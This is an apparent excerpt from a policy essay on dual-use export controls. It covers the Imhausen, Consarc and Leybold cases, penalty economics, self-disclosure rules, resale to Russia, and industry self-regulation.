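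West German officials relied partly on appeals to industry. In early 1986 they asked the chemical industry association to take special care with middlemen from Greece, Malta and Britain. In December the economics ministry told the association's trade committee that any German part in making chemical weapons, including supplying know-how, was out of the question. The association agreed and informed its members. These appeals could not undo a contract that Imhausen had signed two years earlier, and the law gave officials no way to forbid it. The West German government later conceded that the legal framework had been inadequate. It also said that better information sharing might have led to earlier action in a country with about 15 million export consignments a year.

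By February 1989, investigators had found that Imhausen had sent know-how and a control unit to Hong Kong and had probably sent engineers to Libya, all of which was lawful at the time. They could not confirm intelligence reports that goods had been relabelled at sea or that Imhausen's staff had carried documents abroad. These findings were provisional. The government later told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that Mannheim prosecutors were investigating 19 people, chiefly managers at Imhausen and the engineering firm Salzgitter Industriebau, over suspected illegal exports to Libya. In 1990 a Mannheim court sentenced Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for illegal exports and tax evasion. The case therefore included both a crime and a lawful sale that a decent supplier would have refused.

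Alcolac, the American company that Kurdish victims of mustard gas sued, pleaded guilty in 1989 to export violations involving thiodiglycol that went to Iran. By the late 1980s, American exporters needed a licence to send the chemical to Iran or Iraq. The Kurdish suit over sales to Iraq ended before trial, so the court never established what Alcolac knew about those sales.

Even where a licence rule existed, a supplier could break it and face little penalty. LA Weekly reports that in 1984 US customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York seized 1,100 pounds of potassium fluoride, a nerve-gas ingredient, which a trading company named Al Haddad was sending to Iraq's "Ministry of Pesticides". The chemical did not reach Iraq, but the authorities did not charge the company.

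### Why warnings to the chemical industry gave way to licences

The Australia Group's early members used both law and voluntary restraint. Britain put five chemicals under export control after the UN's 1984 finding on Iraq, and by June 1986 it controlled ten. It put a longer list of suspect chemicals on a "warning list" only. A Foreign Office minister told parliament that this list would let companies act "on a voluntary basis" if they had doubts about an order (Hansard, 1986). Eighteen countries were introducing the same list. The minister also said that the government did not intend to interfere with the large legitimate trade in many of these chemicals.

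Britain relied on the seller's judgement for items that were on the longer list but not formally controlled. A company that read the warning and shipped anyway broke no rule that the minister mentioned. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the members also shared the lists with their chemical industries and asked companies to report suspicious transactions. This request was weaker than a requirement to report.

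An archive's summary of a British Foreign Office paper, *Pages 14-15 from FCO 8-6807* (2023), describes one of the group's early meetings, held in Paris. Industry had reacted favourably to the chemical list, and the larger manufacturers were willing to cooperate. Eighteen countries had imposed, or were imposing, export controls on the same eight chemicals. Members believed the controls had raised costs and slowed weapons programmes. But Iraq's capability was still growing and Iran was still buying extensively, and the delegates expected some of the leaks they had identified to be difficult to stop. They named poor exchange of information as the main problem.

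The summary doesn't cover how smaller manufacturers and traders responded, although they had the least to lose by ignoring a voluntary warning. Governments also disagreed. Japan was uneasy about a longer warning list because its existing list worked as a ban on exports to Iran and Iraq. A warning that left British firms free to sell could therefore stop a Japanese sale.

Export licensing gradually replaced the voluntary list. By 1989 the warning list had 50 chemicals, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, reports in *Australia Group (AG)* that it came with a suggestion that members control them. In May 1991 a British trade minister gave parliament a figure of 37 out of the 50, apparently the number that needed a British export licence (Hansard, 1991). Australia Group members later agreed to control all 50 worldwide.

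Governments had several reasons to make this change, although none of these documents records a formal finding that voluntary restraint had failed. The Australia Group existed to make national controls more consistent, and a voluntary list undermined that because each company could apply it differently. The Rabta affair had also shown that when officials disapprove of a legal sale, they can urge and warn but have no law to enforce.

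### Consarc's warning

In 1989 Consarc, a furnace maker in New Jersey, told the Commerce Department about an Iraqi order for high-temperature furnaces before the sale, as the warning lists asked chemical companies to do. Iraq said the furnaces were for making artificial limbs for war victims. Consarc's president, Raymond Roberts, warned that they could be used in nuclear arms development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.J. Firm Seeks Fraud Judgment Against Iraq*. Commerce replied that Consarc didn't need a licence.

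Milhollin (1990) told Congress in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* that Commerce's answer was apparently a mistake, because furnaces of this type were still on the control list. The department, which promoted exports as well as licensing them, seems not to have consulted the government's weapons experts, who might have noticed that the order made up a production line. Consarc was selling two furnaces and its British subsidiary two more, and the four far exceeded what a maker of artificial limbs would need. In June 1990, with shipment close, the State Department contacted the Customs Service, which held the goods for 20 days.

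On 1 July the United States removed such furnaces from its list. The only remaining legal ground for stopping the sale was a rule requiring a licence when an exporter "knows or has reason to know" that an item will be used to make nuclear weapons. Commerce invoked the rule in a letter to Consarc before the 20 days ran out, and the White House blocked the sale on 19 July, two weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

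Consarc described the danger to the authorities and left the decision to them, which is roughly what a catch-all control now requires of a suspicious exporter. This was hardly a refusal. Roberts told JTA that the equipment was consistent with Iraq's stated purposes, and the company was ready to ship (*White House Fearing Intentions Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq*).

Consarc's warning achieved nothing for about a year because the officials who received it were not required to investigate and chose not to. But Washington now knew about the order, and Milhollin argued that the government could stop the furnaces only because Consarc had come forward. If Iraq had ordered the same furnace from another American firm after 1 July, that firm would not have had to apply to export it, and officials might never have heard of the order. If Consarc had quietly refused the order, Iraq could have gone to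 a competitor that said less, with a similar result.

Two of the furnaces in the order were in Scotland, and by July the British authorities could have known as much about them as the Americans did. Milhollin believed that Britain would have had no legal basis for stopping them without the UN embargo that followed the invasion. If he was right, the same warning about the same customer could block a shipment from New Jersey but not one from Scotland. American intelligence agencies had also warned senior officials by June 1989 that Matrix Churchill's Ohio affiliate was an Iraqi front, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms*, but the administration was still rejecting tighter limits on sales to Iraq in May 1990.

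### The missing refusals

This evidence can't establish that suppliers in the 1980s would sell to anyone unless the law stopped them, because investigators mostly began with equipment in Iraq, or a plant in Libya, and worked back to whoever had supplied it. Suppose ten firms sold Iraq a certain kind of machine. Iraq might have approached 12 firms, of which two refused, or 200, of which 190 refused. An inspector tracing the machines would find the same ten sellers either way, although the refusal rate is 17% in the first case and 95% in the second.

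Refusals are rarely recorded, because a sales manager who dislikes an enquiry may not answer it and has no reason to tell a newspaper or a court. The few in the Iraqi record are there because an Iraqi official happened to describe them. In 1989, for instance, China was willing to discuss centrifuge equipment but wanted the IAEA involved, and the Iraqis dropped the request.

The record also misses sales. Albright points out that only Iraq has described its methods in detail, and it did so after losing a war. Suppliers to programmes that inspectors never examined closely may have been just as helpful and escaped notice, particularly if their exports were legal. So the known cases don't give even a minimum or maximum for the share of firms that would sell.

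These cases are better evidence of how sales happened than of how often suppliers agreed to sell. Iraq found enough willing suppliers to bring its centrifuge programme close to running a small group of machines by 1990, whatever the other firms did. The sellers included a seven-person workshop and, in the case of the foundry bid, two major companies, so a firm's size did not guarantee restraint. The best way to estimate the rate would be to compare the number of suspicious enquiries that chemical companies reported under the warning lists with the number of sales that investigators later uncovered, but no member government seems to have published a count of those reports.

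## What do mandatory export controls achieve, and where do they fail?

Between 1987 and 1992, Japan, the United States and Germany all tightened their export laws, mostly in response to scandals over what companies had sold. They did so without first finding out how many suppliers had refused to sell to Iraq.

### Laws written after scandals

The Japanese scandal involved a sale that was already illegal. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, and Kongsberg Trading, a Norwegian company, had supplied advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. Japan had controlled exports by law since 1949 and belonged to COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their limits on exports to communist countries until 1994. The sale broke both Japanese law and COCOM's rules, according to Aoi (2016), in *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*.

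After the sale became public in 1987, Japan raised its penalties and ordered companies to set up internal compliance programmes. In 1988, the US Congress banned Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading from selling their products in the United States for three years, and barred the US government from buying from them or their parent companies for the same period. Congress was punishing foreign firms for a foreign sale by closing a market they wanted, much as a purchasing condition does.

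West Germany had a different problem, because much of what Imhausen supplied for the Libyan plant had been legal. Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992. Aoi reports that penalties rose sharply, the controls covered far more, and companies had to build strict compliance programmes for which top management was legally responsible. According to Bauer and Bromley, the senior manager whom German law makes personally liable is called the "export control responsible person". An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, as a big company can with the cost of a fine. Having a named person in charge also makes it harder for the board to deny responsibility for exports.

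Competition can weaken laws as well as voluntary codes. In their 2009 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised to delete provisions that put German exporters at a disadvantage to their European rivals. The resulting 2013 reform toughened criminal penalties for some deliberate breaches, but careless breaches now generally lead only to fines.

In December 1990 the United States extended its catch-all control to chemical, biological and missile programmes. The control had previously covered only nuclear programmes, and Washington had used it to stop Consarc's furnaces. Aoi attributes the change to the collapse of the Soviet Union, but that came a year later, so Iraq's purchases seem the more likely cause. The European Union adopted a catch-all in 1994. Its members had worried that once goods moved freely between them, sensitive items would leave through whichever country had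 the weakest controls. Japan followed with a partial version in 1996 and a fuller one in 2002. Britain relied on a 1939 wartime act until 2004, twelve years after it opened an inquiry into the Matrix Churchill affair.

Nobody can say how many sales these reforms prevented, for the same reason that nobody can count the refusals of the 1980s. But the reforms did require an American exporter with a suspicion about an unlisted chemical or missile part to apply for a licence or drop the sale, where before it might have mentioned the suspicion to the government.

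### When does a penalty outweigh the profit?

The two pump makers' decision changed when the seller alone faced a large enough penalty. Recent American settlements show roughly how large real penalties are.

Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing computer chips, counted China's National University of Defense Technology among its customers. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The department acted because officials believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence kept selling to the university through an account under another name, Central South CAD Center. BIS (2025) valued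 these sales at $45.3 million. Cadence pleaded guilty, and its combined penalties and forfeiture came to more than $140.6 million (Department of Justice, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, 2025).

The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials sent machines called ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without applying for a licence. BIS (2026) valued the shipments at about $126 million and imposed a penalty of about $252 million, the second-highest in its history.

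BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year describes smaller cases. Indium Corporation exported solder products to Russia without a licence. Integra Technologies sold transistors and related parts to eight Russian users through two distributors, and BIS suspended $1.5 million of the company's $3.3 million penalty.

For each penalty, the table shows how high a seller would have to estimate its chance of being caught for the expected penalty to equal its profit. None of these sources gives the profit on the sales, so the last column assumes it was a fifth of the price.

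| Company | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Chance of being caught needed to cancel the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 | 6% |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | 10% |
| Indium | $96,506 | $180,000 | 1.9 | 11% |
| Integra | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 0.5 | 40% |

A seller who expected a penalty like Cadence's would lose money on average if the chance of being caught were above about 6%. For a seller who expected one like Integra's, the chance would have to be above 40%, or above 74% if the suspended part of the fine never came due.

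BIS could legally fine Applied Materials no more than twice the value of the transaction. That limit makes fines a weak deterrent against the most profitable sales. If half the price is profit, a civil fine deters only a seller who thinks the chance of being caught is at least one in four. Criminal penalties can go further, as they did for Cadence. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that pending legislation could raise fines. Companies also fear other losses. The government can suspend a firm's right to export, and the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer work there.

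The chance of being caught is unknown, but officials seldom visit a buyer before the goods ship. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. In the fiscal year ending that September, it carried out 54 checks on foreign parties before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. A later check may catch a company that lied and help deter others, but it can't prevent the buyer from receiving the goods.

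Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. The increase is weak evidence of a broad crackdown because much of the money came from one company. Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 and $78.5 million of the $84 million in criminal fines. Many of that year's 65 convictions involved smuggling guns to Mexico and the Caribbean, which is not dual-use trade in the sense used here. An ordinary exporter of pumps or solvents would learn little about its own risk from these totals.

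Penalties also have less effect on a company that doesn't know it is breaking the law. Applied Materials (2026) attributes its shipments to a misunderstanding of how the regulations applied. Bosch, the German engineering company, sent the Chinese firm Huawei products that were made outside the United States but still fell under American rules because they were made using US technology. At the time, Bosch's US export compliance team had two people, and BIS found it too small and poorly trained to give accurate guidance on those rules, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Other companies had written to Bosch several times asking whether the rules applied. A large fine can still help in such cases by giving companies a financial reason to hire more compliance staff.

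### Reporting one's own violations

Because officials find so few violations themselves, they offer lower penalties to companies that report their own. In a voluntary self-disclosure, a company that discovers an illegal shipment tells the government, cooperates with the investigation and fixes the cause. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, these reports can also give the agency valuable information about other possible violations.

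Whether a company can expect to save money by reporting its own violation depends on how likely the government is to discover it anyway. If the full penalty is 100 and a company that reports itself pays 50, it can expect to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is better than even. If reporting reduces the penalty to 10, a chance above one in ten is enough. The government can also raise the penalty for hiding a violation. If that penalty rises from 100 to 150 and the penalty for reporting is 50, a company should report once the chance of discovery passes one in three.

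American officials have used both leniency and the threat of harsher penalties to encourage companies to disclose violations. In 2022 BIS promised to resolve disclosures of minor violations within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action. In 2023 it began to treat deliberate nondisclosure of a significant violation as grounds for a harsher penalty, as the official responsible explained in *The New Era of Export Enforcement*. A September 2024 rule formalized these policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a policy of generally not prosecuting companies that report themselves, cooperate and correct the problems, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

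*Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that faster handling of disclosures had not changed their number by April 2023. This is what one would expect, because a company with a minor violation that was unlikely to be discovered still had little to gain from disclosing it. The threat of harsher treatment for companies that stayed silent was too new to have had much effect by then.

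Two cases in 2026 tested the Justice Department's policy. In June, Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under it, and agreed to pay $36 million, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. In October, Extreme Networks, which had sold networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer, received a less generous deal. It did not qualify for full credit because it had come forward only when press coverage was imminent, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). It still avoided prosecution and paid the department about $976,000. A parallel Treasury settlement brought its penalties to more than $2.5 million, according to Appel's *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (2026). The hard task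 for any such policy is to persuade companies to disclose violations that are unlikely to be discovered.

Companies must also believe that self-reporting will earn them the discount. In *Industry and Nonproliferation*, Fuhrmann (2006) found that many American firms had begun to doubt that it earned any reward, despite officials' promises. More recently, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke has warned that if the government penalises disclosing companies more aggressively, others may deal with their violations internally.

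### Western parts and Russian buyers

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested these controls against a buyer with money, urgent needs and many intermediaries. The parts Russia wants are often ordinary. Integra's transistors were not on the US control list, so they needed no licence for most destinations. They did need one for Russia, and some were among the items that the United States and its allies watch most closely because Russia seeks them for its weapons. Integra made 94 unlawful sales, worth almost $6.7 million in all.

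Other sellers were individuals or small traders. BIS's list of convictions for the same fiscal year includes Nikolay Goltsev, who received 40 months in prison over components used in drones and guided missile systems. Three other defendants had helped send common laboratory instruments (oscilloscopes and spectrum analysers) to Russia. A manufacturer with an excellent compliance programme could still lose track of its products once a distributor resold them to people like these.

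The European Union first advised exporters to address resale in their contracts, then made this mandatory. Since March 2024, EU sanctions law has required companies selling certain sensitive goods to most countries outside the bloc to include a contract clause forbidding re-export to Russia. The contract must also provide a remedy if the buyer breaks that clause, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell the authorities.

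The clause gives an honest distributor a reason to question its own customers and lets the manufacturer cancel future deliveries without proving a crime. But a trader set up to supply Russia will sign it as readily as an end-use undertaking, the next buyer in the chain is not a party to the contract, and the manufacturer cannot search the buyer's warehouse. The clause works best on the established distributors that manufacturers depend on for repeat business, which were probably the more careful ones already.

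### What the rules miss

Gaps like the one that let Imhausen sell its know-how keep appearing in export controls. American controls on advanced chips apply most simply when a chip crosses a border, but a customer can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without receiving a chip. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule covering some of this remote access. The law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

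Control lists can also fail by covering too much. A US government review that began in 2009 concluded that the American system was too complicated and that trying to protect so many items left less effort for the most critical ones. Each unnecessary entry delays honest exporters, since the average licence application took 62 days in 2025. It also takes up time that officials could use to question orders like the one for Consarc's furnaces.

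A catch-all control does not need such updating, but it still relies on the exporter to report what it knows. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who their customer, Central South CAD Center, was. The equipment it bought stood on the university's campus, and the two organisations shared personnel. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) describes local staff efforts to re-route sales to a listed customer. More than three years after the first illegal shipment, Cadence froze the account because of its link to the university. It then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, another Chinese company tied to the same people.

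An internal compliance programme is even less useful if the company's leaders are breaking the law. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. If the allegations are true, the manager whom a German-style law would have held responsible might have been one of the conspirators.

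Many companies will do only what the rules demand. In the University of Georgia survey of American exporters that Fuhrmann cites, 22% had no compliance programme and 30% thought that violations happened often or very often. Fuhrmann argued that Washington relied too heavily on threats and treated industry as an adversary, when most violations came from ignorance or carelessness. He proposed more training, and faster licences for companies that adopted agreed good practices. Poland's experience seemed to support his case. During much of the 1990s, Polish officials stopped most of the sales that were halted on security grounds, and companies seldom stopped their own. Poland then strengthened its law, promoted awareness among exporters and required government-certified compliance programmes. But it did all of this at about the same time, so the effect of the training can't be separated from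 that of the legal requirement.

The same complaint has returned. CSIS found in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) makes a similar point. BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email enquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before. Those answers help companies that already know they have a question, but Bosch's two-person team might not have known to ask.

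Licensing also depends on what the government of the day wants, and two administrations with much the same power have used it very differently. The current administration says its predecessor granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025.

### Where national law stops

Even when a national system is well run, a buyer can look for a supplier in another country. Resolution 1540 was meant to address this by requiring every state to adopt controls, but compliance was poor in its early years. Masters (2009) reports in *Nuclear Proliferation* that only 69 states, little more than a third of the UN's members, had control lists, and that 53 of them had laws allowing the lists to be updated. As of mid-2006, states had on average fulfilled 22.2% of the resolution's border and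 export provisions. These figures may overstate real control, because they measured whether a state had a law, not whether the law was any good.

Those figures are out of date, because more states have passed export control laws since Masters's time. Malaysia, where A.Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made, passed a strategic trade law in 2010, and the Philippines and Thailand followed in 2015. But a new law may do little if officials don't enforce it. Russia inspected 230 organisations in 2010 and found 413 export control violations at 102 of them. According to Aoi, the fines totalled 212,000 roubles, which is about 513 roubles per violation, or roughly $17 at the time. In Ukraine, police arrested a senior trade official in 1996 for taking bribes to issue export licences.

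Controls in rich allied countries also leave gaps. BIS told Congress that its controls and those of partner countries still did not match in some areas, and named chip-making equipment as a particular concern. The United States tries to close such gaps by applying its rules to some foreign companies and foreign-made goods, as it did with Bosch. This works on firms that need American technology or customers, but a trader with no interest in either can ignore the rules.

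Masters argued that the underlying fault was placing the duty on states alone. A company can profit from any willing buyer, so he thought incentives had to be strong enough to stop it from selling knowingly and to make it pay for checks that prevent accidental sales. He considered having the Security Council directly fine companies that supplied nuclear weapons programmes or freeze their assets, and holding their directors criminally liable. He also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to help poorer states run their controls, and the Council to punish states that could comply but chose not to.

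Masters saw that the first two ideas depend on states' cooperation, since only states can freeze a bank account or arrest a director. A company based entirely in a country that ignores the resolution would be safe from both. If the Council sanctioned a firm, its owners could start another. Masters expected direct regulation of companies to help only slightly and thought more radical changes were politically impossible.

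His argument is stronger for multinational companies than for small traders. A firm with subsidiaries in several countries can route an order through the country with the weakest law, and a penalty that applied to the whole company would remove that advantage. American law already does some of this. Cadence, an American company, paid penalties for what its Chinese subsidiary's staff had done, and Bosch paid them for exports of goods made outside the United States. The hardest supplier to reach is a small firm that exists only to fill one customer's orders, in a country that doesn't enforce its law, and voluntary codes won't reach it either.

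## Can concern for reputation make a company refuse lawful sales?

An established manufacturer has a reputation to protect, unlike a trader that exists to serve one customer. In the example of the two pump makers, an expected cost above 50 that fell only on the seller was enough to make both refuse. Losing customers can be such a cost, because buyers who dislike a sale can leave the company that made it and still buy from its rival. Unlike a fine, this loss can follow a lawful sale. The best-documented example is Leybold, the German vacuum-equipment maker, which went from supplying Iraq to refusing orders that German law allowed.

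### Three welders in Iraq

Much of Leybold's bad publicity concerned three electron beam welders it sold to Iraq in the 1980s. Albright and Gray (1993), in *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic*, report that two came from Germany and that inspectors linked both to Iraq's centrifuge programme. Iraq used the smaller one for research near Baghdad. It intended the larger one for a centrifuge factory, but the machine was still in its packing when the Gulf War began because an embargo had held back some of its parts. Leybold's American subsidiary exported the third in 1988, and it went to Iraq's missile programme or its military industry more generally.

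Inspectors first said the two German welding machines had special attachments for holding centrifuge rotors, which would have meant someone at Leybold knew what they were for. Leybold replied that these were standard fixtures for tubes, and the inspectors later called that explanation "plausible". The company also said its staff had not known enough to be suspicious. If Khidir Hamza was right that Leybold helped devise cover stories, that second defence is harder to accept for the foundry it offered Iraq. Leybold has always denied knowingly supplying a nuclear weapons programme.

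The press and American officials criticised Leybold heavily, and its managers said the criticism cost the company significant business in Japan and the United States. In October 1990 Leybold installed new management under Horst Heidsieck. It also fired some of its staff, including one very senior official.

Albright (2002), in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System*, dates Leybold's new management to several months before the war. Inspectors were not yet at work in the Iraqi desert, so what they found there may have influenced the company's later policies but cannot explain why it replaced its managers. Later accounts still tend to credit the inspectors with the change. Olson, Finlay and Mufti (2013), in *A Go-to-Market Strategy*, a report from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, write that Leybold became an active partner only after inspectors found its vacuum pumps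 attached to a cyclotron.

### Who could stop an order

Leybold opened a corporate export control office in May 1991 and published a charter in March 1992 that put nonproliferation ahead of commercial interests. Under the charter, Leybold would refuse even a legal export if it knew or had reason to believe that the customer would use the goods to make nuclear weapons or missiles to carry them. This rule applied to exports to countries that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or did not allow international inspection of all their nuclear work, and to other countries that Leybold considered sensitive. It also covered sales within Germany if the goods might end up in such a country.

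Staff had to complete a form at each stage of an order, from the first request for a price to shipment. One early form had 26 questions about the customer, including whether a middleman was involved, whether the equipment would stand near a military site, and whether the customer would keep Leybold's people out of other parts of the plant. Many of the forms needed several signatures before the order could proceed, including one from Bernhard Herkert, the head of the export control office. The shipping department could not release any product, even to a German customer, until the export control office had signed the last form. Sensitive items needed the approval of both Herkert and Heidsieck.

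By August 1992 the forms were compulsory for all products and for spare parts worth more than 5,000 Deutsche marks. They were compulsory for every spare part going to the more than 35 countries that the German government considered sensitive. Employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

Herkert said in 1993 that the office had dealt with about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders. Neither of Albright's accounts gives the number of refusals, so the refusal rate is unclear. The policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutsche marks in lost sales. The company expected to more than make up for this with business elsewhere, but neither account reports whether it did.

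### India and Israel

In 1992 Leybold told Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center that it would no longer supply spare parts for about 100 vacuum pumps it had sold the centre over 20 years. German law permitted the sale of these parts. Soreq's purchasing manager protested that no other company could supply compatible heating elements and that some pumps might stop for good. Herkert answered that Leybold had recently turned down many orders from countries that did not accept full international inspection, and that it had to treat this one the same way.

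That summer Leybold also refused to start up a furnace it had already sold to India's Department of Atomic Energy for civilian use at a nuclear fuel plant in Hyderabad. Its letter to the department said American authorities had "strongly advised" against the work, although it did not come under US jurisdiction. An Indian official accused Leybold of breaking its contract and warned that the government might reconsider doing any business with it. Leybold eventually paid the plant a substantial penalty.

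No published evidence seems to show whether either customer found another supplier. Soreq claimed that it had nowhere else to go, but it was trying to change Leybold's mind. After Leybold denied India another item, a trading company in Bangkok and then a firm in Moscow made the same request. Leybold's records of past enquiries helped it recognise and refuse both. India evidently still wanted the item, but Albright does not report whether it then tried a different manufacturer.

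After Washington blocked Consarc from selling furnaces to Iraq in 1990, the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* named Leybold as an alternative supplier that might fill the order.

### Reputation, law or fear of prosecution?

Bad publicity was only one of the pressures on Leybold. The head of Imhausen had gone to prison in 1990, and under Germany's stricter export law, Heidsieck was the executive personally liable for Leybold's violations. A strict control office was an obvious precaution for him. After the Gulf War, a US Attorney in Connecticut also opened a criminal investigation into whether Leybold had broken the terms of its licence for the third welder. The American officials who advised Leybold not to start the Indian furnace therefore represented a government that could prosecute the company. No successful prosecution followed in either country, but the managers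 could not have known in 1992 that none would.

Selling to Soreq was legal, so the law doesn't directly explain Leybold's refusal. Albright and Gray attribute the company's near-embargo on Israel, India, Pakistan and four other countries entirely to its own policy. But an executive who risks prison may refuse some lawful orders to keep a safe distance from unlawful ones. Leybold worried about its standing with governments as well as the public. v. Engelhardt and Maurer attribute its screening policy to the US government's purchasing power, which is a more concrete incentive than bad press.

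A comparison with another German pump maker that was subject to the same law but did not get the same press coverage would help to separate these causes. If that company also began refusing lawful orders, the law would be the likelier explanation. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

Other companies have become stricter after a bad experience. *Calling All Actors* (Hobbs and Young, 2015) describes Rakon UK, which makes electronic components usable in missile guidance. In 2005 the company learned that one of its products had probably reached Iran's missile programme through Switzerland. It then began to vet customers and record suspicious enquiries, and by 2011 it had rejected about 30 of those enquiries.

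### Can companies be persuaded before a scandal?

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wanted companies to make commitments like Leybold's without a scandal to prompt them. They proposed adding nonproliferation to the sustainability reporting that many firms already do on pollution and labour standards. A chief executive would sign a pledge, the company would publish figures on its performance, and investors would favour the firms that did best.

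Hund, Kurzrok and colleagues (2013), in *Summary of FY13 Industry Interviews*, asked American makers and distributors of nuclear dual-use items about the idea. They contacted 57 firms and conducted 13 interviews, so the answers may overrepresent companies with an interest in the subject. Even these interviewees disagreed. One thought a pledge could rally employees. Another objected that the comparison with diamonds failed because consumers buy diamonds but don't care about dual-use goods. One found investors' role the most compelling part of a code of conduct, while another expected nonproliferation to be a "footnote issue" for investors. A supplier whose large customers regularly asked for proof of compliance wanted a certificate to show them, but someone else feared that a public seal of approval would make the company a target.

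The most popular suggestion was a tax break for compliance software and training. This would make caution cheaper whatever anyone thought of the company.

Some of these firms already did more than the law required. One had stayed out of Libya in the late 2000s as restrictions were easing, partly because the extra checks would have cost more than the business was worth. Another spent $250,000 a year on export controls and intended to keep its programme, although its representative complained that the government had fined TW Metals only $500,000 for 45 shipments through Canada to China and Israel. That fine equalled two years of compliance spending at the interviewee's company, so a firm with the same budget that expected one such fine every five years would save money by having no programme.

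The strictest system belonged to a firm that had recently had its own nonproliferation problems. It had a sales representative visit any foreign company that bought more than $30,000 of controlled goods a year. A second representative, from a different sales region, had to repeat the visit within 90 days. The firm shipped the goods to a secure warehouse in the buyer's country, and the warehouse released them only to the approved user. This also gave the firm a better idea of where its products were, which improved its ordinary business.

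Hund and Weise (2016), in *Engaging Industry in Supporting Self Regulation*, report a review of 254 Japanese companies' public statements. Only 31 of the companies, or 12%, clearly and specifically described their commitment to export control and nonproliferation on their websites. The share was 5 out of 14 in electric manufacturing but 1 out of 21 in chemicals. The reviewer mostly picked companies that appeared on more than one government or industry list connected with trade security, so the share in Japanese industry as a whole is probably lower. The result suggests that few of these companies saw much commercial value in publicising their restraint, though a website can't show how many orders a company refuses.

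The Toshiba case gave companies a well-known reason to worry about their reputations. Hund and Weise recall that members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio at the Capitol after a subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, sold milling machines to the Soviet Union. The parent company, which apparently had not known about the sale, paid for an extensive apology campaign in the American media. Toshiba was vulnerable because Americans bought its radios, whereas a firm that sells only valves to other factories has no consumers to offend. Toshiba Machine's sale was also illegal, so the case is not direct evidence that concern for reputation makes companies refuse lawful sales.

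### The case for partnership

Stewart (2012) argues in *Antiproliferation* that almost all firms will try to avoid direct involvement in weapons programmes. In this view, the main problem is that firms often lack the systems, expertise and information to recognise a dangerous order, so governments should work with them as partners. Interatom, which trained Iraqi centrifuge staff without knowing who they were, fits this description, but H&H Metalform does not. The claim about "almost all" firms is hard to check because companies rarely record their refusals.

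Hobbs and Young propose combining punishments and incentives with new standards of behaviour within industry. They borrow a six-step scale from the study of workplace security: subversion, avoidance, apathy, compliance, participation and ownership. Governments can use penalties and rewards to push a company as far as compliance. To reach the last two steps, they argue, companies need to expect more of one another, and large firms should require better checks from their suppliers.

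Their best commercial example is Westcon, a distributor of telecommunications equipment. Its new export control system at first led it to cancel millions of pounds' worth of orders, but Westcon's own compliance manager estimated that over six years the company had gained significantly more business than it had turned away. Some of the new customers might have come anyway, and others may simply have wanted a supplier whose shipments would not be held up at the border. This preference rewards a company for following the rules efficiently, not for refusing lawful sales.

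Olson and colleagues at the Stimson Center conducted about 85 interviews with industry and 52 with US officials, and concluded that the most vigilant companies were at an economic disadvantage. Their report, *Partners in Prevention* (2014), proposed a "trusted exporter" scheme to offset this disadvantage and make the rewards for vigilance more definite. Companies would receive broader export licences if they met standards, written by industry and recognised by the government, for checking customers. Outside auditors would review the companies periodically. The task force behind the proposal still saw law as the main safeguard.

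A broader licence is most useful to companies that export many controlled items. It offers little to the maker of a pump just below the control threshold, who usually needs no licence. The government also has to deliver the benefits it promises. Members of an American customs programme that offered fewer inspections in return for better security told Olson and colleagues that they often did not get these benefits.

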